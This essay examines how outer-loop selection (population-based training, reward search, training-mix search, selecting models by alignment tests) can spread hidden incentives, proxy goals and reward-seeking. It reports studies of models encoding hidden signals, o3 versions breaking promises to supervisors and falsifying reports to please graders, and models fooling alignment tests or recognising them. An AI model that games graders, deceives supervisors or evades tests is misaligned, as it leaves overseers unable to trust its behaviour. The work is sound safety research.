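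The researchers ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using matching random seeds and training 20 learners in each trial. Every 10 steps, PBT selected learners by accuracy and copied their weights, without changing any settings. With PBT, the recommenders reached higher accuracy and got there sooner. PBT also made users' interests drift faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user.

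Some of this could be a by-product of better predictions, because an accurate recommender strengthens people's tastes by showing them more of what they like. The researchers therefore compared the shift at equal accuracy. PBT caused more shift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. That is plausible, but this after-the-fact comparison doesn't prove it, because learners that reach the same accuracy in different ways may be at different stages of a run and have different audiences.

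Some shift occurs in the simulation whatever the recommender does, so the relevant finding is the extra shift under PBT. That extra shift depended on the researchers making types of user roughly equally common at the start and making loyalties change faster than interests. In the main experiments, the rate for loyalties was 10 times the rate for interests.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. If there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop acts, so any future benefit a learner creates goes to a different learner.

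If a cooperator and a defector swap places after each round of the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperator always arrives where someone has just defected and earns −1, while the defector arrives where someone has just cooperated and earns 0.5. PBT now copies the defector, and defection is the intended behaviour. Swapping breaks the link between a learner's usual action and its surroundings, so it works whether the outer loop selects for long-term reward or exploits that link within a single round. Swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without an outer loop, and every Q-learner passed. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

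Context swapping failed in the news simulation. Combined with PBT, it made no clear difference to how fast or how far the audience shifted, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies start out identical but diverge, so what works for one audience may be wrong for another. A real news site would have the same problem, since it could divide its readers into groups but could not keep the groups identical or stop them from talking to one another.

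### When the outer loop scores too little of a run

In these tests, the outer loop selected for behaviour whose benefits came too late for the inner loop to detect. An outer loop can also have too short a horizon for the training it controls. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied outer loops that tune the learning rate by scoring a short stretch of training, because scoring full runs thousands of times would take too much compute. These loops set learning rates far too low.

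The mechanism requires noise and a loss that is much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose a model has two weights, each of which contributes 0.5 to the loss. The steep weight is close to its best value, but noisy data keep moving it around. The shallow weight is 10 units from its best value, and the loss slopes so gently that a step at a learning rate of 1 covers only 1% of the distance. Halving the learning rate makes the steep weight move less in response to noise, which reduces its expected contribution to 0.25 after one step, while the shallow weight's contribution hardly changes. The total is about 0.75, compared with 0.99 at the original rate, so an outer loop that minimizes the loss after one step will choose the lower rate.

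But the noise can be reduced later, so a good schedule makes progress on the shallow weight first and lowers the learning rate near the end. After 200 steps, the shallow weight contributes 0.009 to the loss at a rate of 1, and 0.067 at a rate of 0.5. The short-sighted choice reduced the noise early, which could have been done at any time, and gave up progress on the shallow weight, which takes many steps.

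Wu and colleagues measured how much planning only one step ahead hurts on a problem of the same kind with 1,000 weights. A schedule chosen to minimize the loss at step 250 reached an expected loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 63.86 for a schedule that minimized the loss one step ahead at every point. When they removed the noise, planning one step ahead worked as well as planning the whole run.

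They then tuned schedules for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, scoring each schedule after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 training steps. They trained networks for 20,000 steps under the chosen schedules. The schedule chosen at 100 steps left a training loss more than 1,000 times higher than the one chosen at 20,000. The difference in the networks' error rates was less extreme.

How much the bias matters depends on the task. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compared short and full horizons in runs of 200 or 1,000 steps. Scoring the full run gave substantially better final results on small, simple datasets but made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Where the bias is strong, more outer optimization makes results worse. For example, the outer loop of Metz and colleagues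 moved away from a nearly ideal learning rate.

PBT has this fault too, as the learning-rate schedules in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* showed. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) tries to fix it by dividing the population into groups that select at different intervals. Groups with short intervals make quick gains, while those with long intervals keep settings whose benefits take longer to appear.

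Judging learners over a longer period corrects short-horizon bias, but it also gives the outer loop more opportunity to reward learners for influencing their future data. Developers have a strong practical reason to lengthen the period, and may not know that a short one was keeping an incentive hidden. *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues more generally that anyone who takes comfort from a model seeking reward only within a limited period has to make sure that the limit really holds. It gives the example of a developer who edits the rewards for a task after it is finished, which could give a model a reason to care about what happens after the task ends.

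### From toy environments to language models

The prediction and prisoner's dilemma tests are deliberately tiny, so a learner that can pick up an incentive will almost certainly pursue it. They prove that adding an outer loop can change behaviour with no change to the reward, and they isolate why it does. They can't show how often this happens in large systems, where an incentive may be too hard to discover or too weak to matter.

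They also don't show that selection produces planning. *non myopia stories*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes 100 hypothetical programs that collect stamps. Gradient descent updates them every 10 days, and every 50 days an outer loop replaces the 50 worst with copies of the 50 best. The post predicts that this will select programs that maximize stamps over all the days. A commenter objects that it would select only behaviour resembling whatever earned stamps in the past. The learners in the prisoner's dilemma are consistent with this objection, because a learner with one weight can have a habit of cooperating but can't foresee anything. The distinction may matter little for a news site, since driving readers away does the same damage whether it is a habit or a plan. It matters more in new situations, where a planner could find ways of influencing its data that selection never tested.

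Evan Hubinger has written code that replicates parts of the prisoner's dilemma test, and one of the original researchers has suggested running it on language models. According to *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, the difficulty is telling the model its goal, because stating it in a prompt makes the result depend on the wording. Training the model briefly on same-round rewards is cleaner, and cooperation after such training would be more worrying. But a model might cooperate because it imitates far-sighted people in its training data, or it might recognize a test it has read about. The post is a proposal and reports no results.

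Experiments on language models have so far each covered only part of the problem. *MONA* (2025) tested whether training each step only on its own reward keeps an incentive hidden. In one task, a Gemini model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also trained the rewriting, and the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the text. It described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the rewriting was trained only on its own reward, the model did not do this.

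The researchers then changed how they scored the rewriting. A frozen model made the loan decision from the rewritten text, and the rewriting step was rewarded based on the result. The hints about nationality came back. Each step still trained only on its own reward, but the reward for rewriting now carried information about the later loan decision. The experiment had no outer loop, but an outer loop that ranks models by their final results also brings in information about later steps.

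Developers now have a practical reason to add such a loop to language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) used a form of PBT on groups of eight models during reinforcement learning. On a set of logic puzzles, models trained separately from well-tuned settings averaged 75.4% on test questions, while models that also copied weights from one another, with no changes to their settings, averaged 77.7%. When the starting settings were poor, models trained separately averaged 40.9% and those that copied weights averaged 70.1%. Changing the settings as well raised the average to 76.4%.

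Xu and colleagues also trained fresh models with the settings that the population had reached by the end of a run on other reasoning tasks. These models did better than models with the original settings but worse than the population itself, so some of the benefit came from copying trained weights. Weight copying is therefore useful for ordinary engineering reasons, and it is also how PBT spread cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

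The study didn't look for hidden incentives, and its puzzles leave little room for them because the answer to one puzzle doesn't affect the next. There would be more room in a model that keeps learning from its own users, because its answers influence who returns and what they ask. A direct test would train groups of language models in an environment where answers affect later tasks. One group would copy weights, another would copy only settings, and a third would copy nothing.

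## What happens when reward functions and learning rules are selected

Population-based training spreads habits by copying weights. A search can also shape a model by choosing what it gets rewarded for, as evolution did with hunger and affection. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a simple version of this in 1991. Their creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees to shelter in and carnivores that hunted them. Each creature inherited two small neural networks. One rated how good the creature's situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other chose its actions and learned to raise that rating. The simulation had no hand-written fitness function. Creatures reproduced when they gathered enough energy, and their offspring inherited slightly altered genes.

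Populations that both evolved and learned survived better than populations that did only one. Ackley and Littman then let one successful population run far past the original time limit and tracked how fast its genes changed. Early on, selection held the genes for liking plants nearly constant. Later, creatures approached plants from birth, and selection held the genes for that behaviour constant instead. The genes for liking plants began to drift, because a creature that approaches plants from birth eats just as well without liking them. The population eventually died out.

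Selection thus kept a drive accurate only while behaviour depended on it. Population-based training also passes on learned behaviour, so a reward that it tunes could drift in the same way once the copied models' behaviour no longer depends on that reward. A developer who then trained a new model on the reward would be relying on a signal that selection no longer kept accurate.

### Why the best reward usually isn't the true score

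In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned the question of where rewards come from into a formal problem, which they developed further with Jonathan Sorg in 2010. They called it the optimal reward problem:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, E \rangle} \big[ F(h) \big]$$

A(r) is a learning agent that trains on the reward r. E is an environment drawn from a distribution P, h is the agent's lifetime history in E, and F is the fitness of that history. The outer loop searches a set of rewards, 𝓡, for the one whose learners reach the highest average fitness. The agent trains on F only if F is the reward the search selects.

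Suppose the true score, F, is one of the candidate rewards. Training on the best candidate then scores at least as well on F as training on F itself, and it scores better whenever this particular learner learns faster from another reward. A search that works perfectly will therefore reject F whenever a more helpful substitute is available.

One of the worked examples puts an agent in a small grid of rooms with two boxes. The agent has to open a box and eat the food before it escapes, and fitness is the number of meals. In one version, the boxes contain no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward functions in this version rewarded both eating and opening boxes. Agents with these reward functions opened empty boxes for half their lives, and were already good at it when the food arrived.

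An example with invented numbers shows when it helps to also reward an agent for opening boxes. Suppose that an agent rewarded only for eating needs 2,000 steps to learn to open boxes for food once food appears, and then eats every 20 steps. An agent that is also rewarded for opening boxes can get the food immediately, but the extra reward makes it miss 2% of its meals.

| Length of life | Meals, reward for eating only | Meals, reward for opening boxes too |
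|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 150 | 245 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 24,900 | 24,500 |

The search picks the second reward in the short life, but it picks fitness itself in the long life, where the head start matters less than the wasted meals. The gap between the best reward and the true score thus depends on the learner's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis made this point in another 2010 paper, where the limits included how far ahead an agent could plan. An agent that looks two steps ahead can't see food five steps away, but it can follow a reward for getting closer. Real learners always have limits, so competent selection normally produces proxy goals, though better learners should need them less.

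This weakens Pope's answer that developers have more freedom than evolution in what to reward. If they leave the choice to a search, there is selection pressure against using that freedom.

Testing in more varied environments helps less than one might expect, because a search can select a proxy reward even when the tests include the case in which the proxy fails. Suppose the robot rewarded for dust scores 95 in homes without plants and 40 in homes with them, while a robot rewarded for clean floors scores 85 everywhere. If the search ranks rewards by average score, it will choose the dust reward as long as fewer than about 18% of the test homes have plants.

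There is a partial remedy in reward shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that certain extra rewards can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has to take the form

$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the rate at which the agent discounts future rewards. With no discounting, an agent that gains 1 point when a box opens loses it again when the box closes, so it can't profit from opening boxes forever. A search could be free to choose Φ while the true score stayed in the reward. The developer would have to measure that score during every run, which is often too slow or expensive, and the proof doesn't guarantee that a network with limited training will learn the best behaviour.

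### Learned rewards in small worlds

Singh and colleagues tried candidate rewards one by one, which restricted them to simple ones, such as a liking for certain objects. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) uses a method that scales better. The reward is a recurrent network that takes the agent's lifetime history so far as input and outputs a number at each step. The agent starts with random weights and learns from this number alone. The outer loop computes how a small change to the reward network would have changed the agent's learning, and adjusts the network to raise the true score over the agent's whole lifetime. Tracing this effect through thousands of updates would take too much computing, so the method traces only a limited number and uses another network to estimate the rest.

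The researchers tested the method in several grid worlds. In one, a goal was hidden in the same place for all 200 episodes of an agent's life. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to keep returning there. Nobody had specified that the reward should encourage curiosity. The search produced such a reward because curiosity was useful. The reward stopped encouraging curiosity after the first success because no agent in the search had ever had a second goal to find.

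Another world contained three objects, A, B and C. For each lifetime, the researchers drew the value of A from between −1 and 1 and that of C from between 0 and 0.5, while B was never worth more than 0. The learned reward led the agent to try A and C and then return to the better one, and discouraged it from visiting B throughout. In a third world, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalize the agent for visiting the better object, which made the agent's behavior less fixed and helped it adapt faster.

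These drives make sense in the environments that produced them. But if B became valuable, the learned reward would probably still steer agents away from it, and if the swaps stopped, it might keep punishing good behaviour at the same times as before. These are predictions, since the researchers tested neither case. The reward network has one advantage over human hunger. Its input includes the true rewards the agent has received so far, so it could in principle respond to a surprise. However, the search selected the network only for responding to the kinds of surprise that occurred during training.

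Zheng and colleagues also reversed the controls for new agents, gave others extra diagonal moves, and trained still others with Q-learning, a different algorithm from the one used to learn the reward. The reward was still useful in each case, because it depended on where the agent ended up and not on which action took it there. Two methods that passed on trained behaviour instead of a reward did poorly when the controls were reversed. The researchers describe the reward as conveying what to do and the trained behaviour as conveying how to do it. The goal stayed the same in all these tests, so they show that a good reward can carry over to learners other than the one it was selected for. A mistaken reward could presumably carry over too.

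Search over rewards has also worked in a more demanding game, a capture-the-flag version of Quake III. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) describes a 2019 system by Jaderberg and colleagues that used evolutionary search to set rewards based on game points. Agents learned from points for events such as picking up a flag, while the search adjusted how much each event was worth and selected for winning. Because people had chosen the list of events, the search could produce an agent that overvalued picking up flags but not one with an entirely new goal.

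### A learning rule that nobody wrote

In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that they had found a complete reinforcement-learning rule by search, meaning a rule that turns an agent's experience into changes in its behaviour. In a hand-written rule, the agent usually also learns to predict something that people have defined, such as how much reward to expect. Oh and colleagues kept some of these predictions but added others with no fixed meaning. A separate network took the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and set targets for both its behaviour and its predictions. The search adjusted this network so that a population of agents collected more reward across many games. The search therefore determined what the extra predictions were about, as well as how the agent used them.

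The rule learned from 57 Atari games beat every existing rule on that benchmark, including the one in DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero. It also outperformed several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used in the search. The researchers found that the rule's extra predictions carry information about large upcoming rewards and about how certain the agent's later choices will be. They also found that the rule uses later predictions to correct earlier ones, as some hand-written rules do. But these findings only partly describe the rule's behaviour, and because the rule is a neural network, an engineer can't check it line by line as one can with Lion's formula.

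This result counts against Byrnes's expectation that people would keep designing the learning algorithms themselves. People still chose the inputs, the outputs and the general form of the update, but the search found the part that makes the rule better than its rivals, and nobody fully understands that part. The result is weaker evidence for misaligned goals, because the rule takes the game's own reward as an input, so an agent in a new game learns from that game's score. When Oh and colleagues used their rule to train new agents in new environments, the agents did well at what those environments rewarded.

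The most important test would be to move a learner to a world where its selected reward and the true score favor different behavior, and see which one it follows. None of these experiments did this. According to the formal argument, selection will often choose a proxy, and Zheng and colleagues' rewards clearly contain assumptions about the worlds they came from. We can still only guess how badly a capable learner would behave when those assumptions fail.

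### Varied training and reward-seeking

With language models, a search may influence goals without touching the reward function, simply by choosing the tasks. Reinforcement learning on the weights is itself a kind of selection among behaviours, so a trait can spread because it accompanies success, even if nothing rewards the trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait under selection. In its simplest form, for answers that are copied in proportion to their reward, the equation is

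$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, s)}{\bar{R}}$$

Here, s is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the others, R is the reward, and bars denote averages. Suppose 10% of answers have the trait and earn 0.8 on average, while the others earn 0.6. The average reward is 0.62, and the trait's share rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.62, or about 2.9 percentage points, in one round. In a simulation where reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality that was correlated with the trait, the equation tracked the trait's spread very closely under a standard training method. A trait that no answer showed at the start could not spread.

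One trait that might spread this way is reward-seeking, in which a model forms beliefs about whatever grades its work and acts on what it thinks the grader will reward. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy model to examine when this habit should prevail over "local" skills that suit one kind of task. In the toy model, reward-seeking can prevail if it earns more reward from the start or if the AI gets better at it faster. More varied training tasks can favor reward-seeking because a local skill improves mainly through practice on its own task, while predicting what a grader will reward may improve through practice on any task.

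Suppose a fixed amount of training is divided equally among 100 environments. Training in one environment counts fully toward learning there. In each of the others, it counts 0.01 as much for local skills and 0.1 as much for reward-seeking. In each environment, local skills then get (1 + 99 × 0.01) / 100, or about 2%, of the learning they would have got from training on that environment alone. Reward-seeking gets (1 + 99 × 0.1) / 100, or about 11%. With only one environment, both would have developed equally fast. In the post's results, a habit that is rarer at first needs more variety to take over, and the relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

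The model assumes that local skills don't help a reward-seeker, that each answer either is or isn't reward-seeking, and that transfer between environments adds up. A commenter points out that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should favour any general skill, and developers want most general skills. Another commenter suggests that knowing what the grader wants may add little for an AI that still has to learn how to do each task, and that a penalty for the extra reasoning would count against reward-seeking.

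Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework. It breaks the change in a trait's frequency into separate, measurable training pressures. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

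Measuring reward-seeking is hard because a model that seeks its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain style of code while the company's leadership prefers the opposite style. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The difference in how often the two copies use the style measures how much the model favours the grader's preference over the leadership's. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, since the model might disbelieve the claim or recognize a test.

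The researchers applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run for capabilities that included no safety training. On coding style, later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward finishing | Broke it when it believed graders reward honesty | Difference |
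|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to this 87% rate before reading any of the documents, which suggests it already acted as though finishing was what counted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, describes the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports. The researchers also checked the method on models with known habits. One that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward shifted 86 points towards the grader on a coding-style question, compared with 33 for the original model. A weaker cheater based on another model shifted far less.

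Højmark and colleagues compared versions of one model that differed in how much training they had received, not in how varied it was, so their results are consistent with the prediction about variety but don't test it. The effect also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ.

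An outer loop might choose the mix of training environments by ranking mixes on how capable the resulting models are. Varied mixes will probably often win, because they prepare models for unfamiliar tasks. If the prediction that variety encourages reward-seeking is right, the search will also select for reward-seeking, even though nobody designed it to. It could do so with a single bit of information, the choice between a narrow mix and a broad one. Capability tests don't favor models that do the work for the intended reasons, and a model that is good at guessing what a test checks might even score higher.

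Training in more varied environments is the usual way to correct a proxy goal. For example, adding enough homes with plants would expose the flaw in the dust reward. But variety can also favor reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will do well in every new environment that has a grader. Its behavior becomes a problem where there is no grader or the grader is easily fooled.

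People who choose training mixes by hand to improve capability will also tend to favor variety. A search is faster, and it removes the step where someone asks why one mix did better than another. Nobody has yet published the obvious experiment, which would use a search to choose mixes for capability, train new models on the winning mixes, and compare their reward-seeking with that of models trained on equally large but narrower mixes.

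### The programmer as the designer of drives

Byrnes assumes that programmers will write the reward function of a brain-like AI. A programmer can think about homes outside the test set and consider what a robot that values dust would do with a flowerpot. A search that ranks rewards by score uses only results from the test homes, so it will favor any reward that raises the score there, even if the advantage doesn't carry over to other homes. But *Automatic Reward Design* notes of the work by Singh and colleagues that intuition alone isn't always enough to devise a good reward. For example, few people would have thought of rewarding an agent for playing with empty boxes.

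Programmers also write proxies into rewards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that people's beliefs about how to reach their goals often distort the rewards they write or that machines learn from them, so that the rewards mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. A person who rewards a robot for collecting dust makes the same substitution as the search, but has a reason that someone else can question.

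*Reward Function Design* treats human social instincts as proof that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless, and raises the question of what principle makes them work. Evolution found those instincts through blind search, so an automated search could also happen on a reward function that produces kind agents. But it would keep that function only as long as kindness raised the score, and people wouldn't necessarily know which part of the function produced the kindness.

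Foresight also has limits, as Byrnes's story of the demigod Ev illustrates, and they apply to a programmer who writes a reward for a system that will invent new technology. But the programmer or a colleague can at least reexamine the reward whenever they think of a new possibility. When an automated search produces the reward, how well people can do this depends on the form the reward takes. They can read a reward for grams of dust in the code and question it, but they have to infer the drives in Zheng and colleagues' recurrent network from what it rewards in the worlds where someone has tried it.

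## Whether choosing setups by alignment tests keeps the tests honest

A search that ranks setups by capability alone may select for unwanted behaviour. Developers can add an alignment test, which checks for unwanted behaviour such as deception. They can include the test in the inner objective, so that gradient descent adjusts the weights to pass it, or leave it out of training and use it in the outer loop to decide which finished models to keep.

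The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that keeping an alignment test out of training is far safer than training on it. The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes his argument but defends some training on such tests. If MacDermott is right, an outer loop can reduce the risk of misalignment as well as add to it.

### Discarding the models that fail

In MacDermott's example, developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, and 10% of the ideas work. Their alignment test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the model is aligned or misaligned. But the test is easy to fool, because a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails can make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

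If the loss includes a penalty for failing the test, gradient descent can easily remove that penalty for a misaligned model by making the small change that fools the test. In the end every model passes, but still only 10% are aligned. MacDermott considers this result likely but not certain, because nobody can be sure how a penalty will alter training.

Now suppose the developers leave the test out of the loss. They train a model, test it at the end, and if it fails, throw it away and try another idea. Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned. With A for "the model is aligned" and T for "the model passes the test", Bayes' rule gives the general result:

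$$P(A \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(T \mid A)\,P(A) + P(T \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

Training against the test pushes the pass rates of both aligned and misaligned models, P(T | A) and P(T | not A), towards 1. The probability that a model that passes is aligned, P(A | T), then approaches P(A), the share of aligned models before any testing.

MacDermott compares the two methods to two ways of finding a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. If the searcher stops strangers in the street, most of those who translate it correctly will know French, but a poster offering a large cash prize for the translation will also bring correct answers from people who looked it up.

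Selection carries little information, which helps explain the difference. In the example, 18% of the models pass, so keeping only those supplies log₂(1/0.18), or about 2.5 bits. Fooling a test may require a precise change to many weights, which gradient descent can specify but 2.5 bits can't. The same limit that made evolution rely on proxies partly protects the test here, though selection can still keep a model that happens to fool it, as 90 of the misaligned models do.

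### When the search learns from earlier scores

MacDermott admits that real developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than picking ideas at random until one passes, and that they usually want the highest score they can get. He still thinks that ordinary validation is much closer to random retrying than to gradient descent, and points out that overfitting to validation data tends to be a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. That is true of image classifiers, but they have no goals to hide, so it may not be true of models that could hide their goals from an alignment test.

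Suppose a search adapts to the test until 50% of misaligned models pass instead of 10%, while everything else stays the same. The share of aligned models among those that pass falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 17%. If 90% of misaligned models pass, the share is back to 10% and the test is useless.

Learning from scores doesn't always have this effect. If the test's mistakes are random, a search that returns to a successful idea and trains a second model with it gets independent evidence about that idea. Of the 1,000 ideas, 81 aligned ones and 9 misaligned ones would pass twice, so 90% of the remaining ideas would be aligned. If the same misaligned ideas pass every time, repeating them leaves the aligned share at 50%.

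The danger comes from searches that modify ideas and build on whichever version scores best. Many small changes to a misaligned setup may raise its score without changing the model's goals. For example, a data mix with more documents about alignment testing might produce models that are better at recognizing a test. A search could find that mix without anyone noticing why it scored well. Population-based training would be even closer to training against the test, because it also copies weights.

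### Rare successes and shared failures

The result also depends heavily on how many ideas work to begin with. In MacDermott's example, 1% of the ideas on a list work, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test. Discarding the models that fail then raises the share of aligned models from 1% to about 2%. The table applies Bayes' rule to this case and several others.

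| Situation | Aligned before testing | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDermott's main example | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| The search has partly adapted to the test | 10% | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| The test can't tell the models apart | 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Few ideas work and the test is weak | 1% | 90% | 45% | 2% |
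| Models must pass two tests with unrelated errors | 10% | 81% | 1% | 90% |

The last row shows why a second test can be worth so much, provided that it makes different mistakes from the first.

All these figures treat each idea as a separate draw. But a commenter on MacDermott's argument expects ideas to succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy or hard in general. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance is 10%. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. Developers who keep trying will eventually get a pass whether or not any of their ideas work, so they end up with an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as without the test.

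Real ideas fall somewhere between these extremes, but the setups in an automated search may be close to the bad extreme, because they often differ only in a few hyperparameters. Pope claims that architecture choices are "values neutral." If he is right, an architecture search does little to make models less aligned, but using an alignment test to choose among architectures can't make models more aligned either, because selection helps only if the candidates differ in whether they produce aligned models.

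The number of failures is therefore part of the evidence. If 30 models failed before one passed, a developer who reports only the pass leaves out information needed to interpret the result.

### When training on the test might be better

One reply to MacDermott questions whether the share of aligned models would stay at 10% when developers train on the test. It uses Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

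$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\text{not } A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)}$$

In MacDermott's example, passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by 9, from 1 to 9 to even odds. Training on the test may reduce that multiplier to 1, so that passing is no longer evidence of alignment. But if the training also raises the share of aligned models to 60%, the developers are better off than with a test that still worked and a final share of 50%. A claim that one method is better has to account for both the share of models that are aligned before testing and how much passing the test changes the odds.

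Training on a test could raise the share of aligned models. Early in training, a model may not be capable enough to fool the test, so the easiest way to pass may be to behave well for the right reasons. If values formed early tend to last, the model could keep them after it becomes able to cheat. The reply compares this to raising children, since some tests of character work on children but not on adults. A badly chosen test can lower that share. If developers reward a model for confessing to few mistakes, they may favour a dishonest model that never confesses over a mostly aligned one that does.

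A company may also run out of money before it trains a model that passes. With the 18% pass rate in MacDermott's example, getting one takes 5.6 training runs on average. If the company can afford only three runs, there is a 55% chance that all three models fail, and it may then be tempted to release one anyway. Only about 1% of the models that fail are aligned.

The reply's advice is to use good tests on cheap, disposable runs to identify bad ideas, then stop using those ideas. This makes better use of the results than trying ideas at random, but because the scores guide the search, the tests will lose some of their value over time.

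According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, tests stay more informative when developers keep them out of training and when they fail in different ways from the tests used in training, but in a few experiments, training against sufficiently strong or varied detectors produced honest models instead of evasive ones. MacDermott's argument is sound for a test that is easy to fool and doesn't improve the models trained on it. Developers have to run experiments to find out whether a particular test is like that.

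### The best of many noisy scores

Choosing the model with the highest score also usually means choosing one that was luckier than the others, because scores depend partly on chance. This happens even if every model is honest and no search adapts to the test.

Suppose that 20 models each behave well in 90% of situations. Developers test each model in 100 situations chosen at random, so a typical score is off by about 3 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 95 on average. With 100 such models, it will be about 97. If the developers tested the top scorer again in new situations, it would score 90 on average, like the rest.

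A pass mark doesn't solve this. If the mark is 95, each of these 20 models has only a 6% chance of passing, but there is about a 70% chance that at least one will. A pass after many attempts is weak evidence unless better models would have passed much more often.

If errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest score among N equally good models will on average exceed their true level by no more than

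$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

This bias grows slowly with the number of models and shrinks as the test gets longer, because quadrupling the number of situations halves σ. When the models really do differ, the top scorer is likely to be better than average, so it can still be a good choice even though the bias makes its score misleading.

A dispute about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, is a real example of this. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The paper's conference abstract adds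 that the company with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they used its models to measure the effect. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. On the usual scale for such scores, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of votes. The paper also simulates the advantage of private testing, but it reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

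Arena, the organization that runs the leaderboard, replied that the size of the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raises the best score by about 11 points, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. They did, but that isn't evidence against the bias, because choosing the best score takes advantage of this random variation. With margins of about 20 points either way, two identical models would typically score about 12 points apart.

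Arena's stronger argument, made in its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, is that some of the gain from testing many variants comes from luck and some from finding a variant that voters really do prefer. In the note, Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of what a benchmark is for. Arena also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

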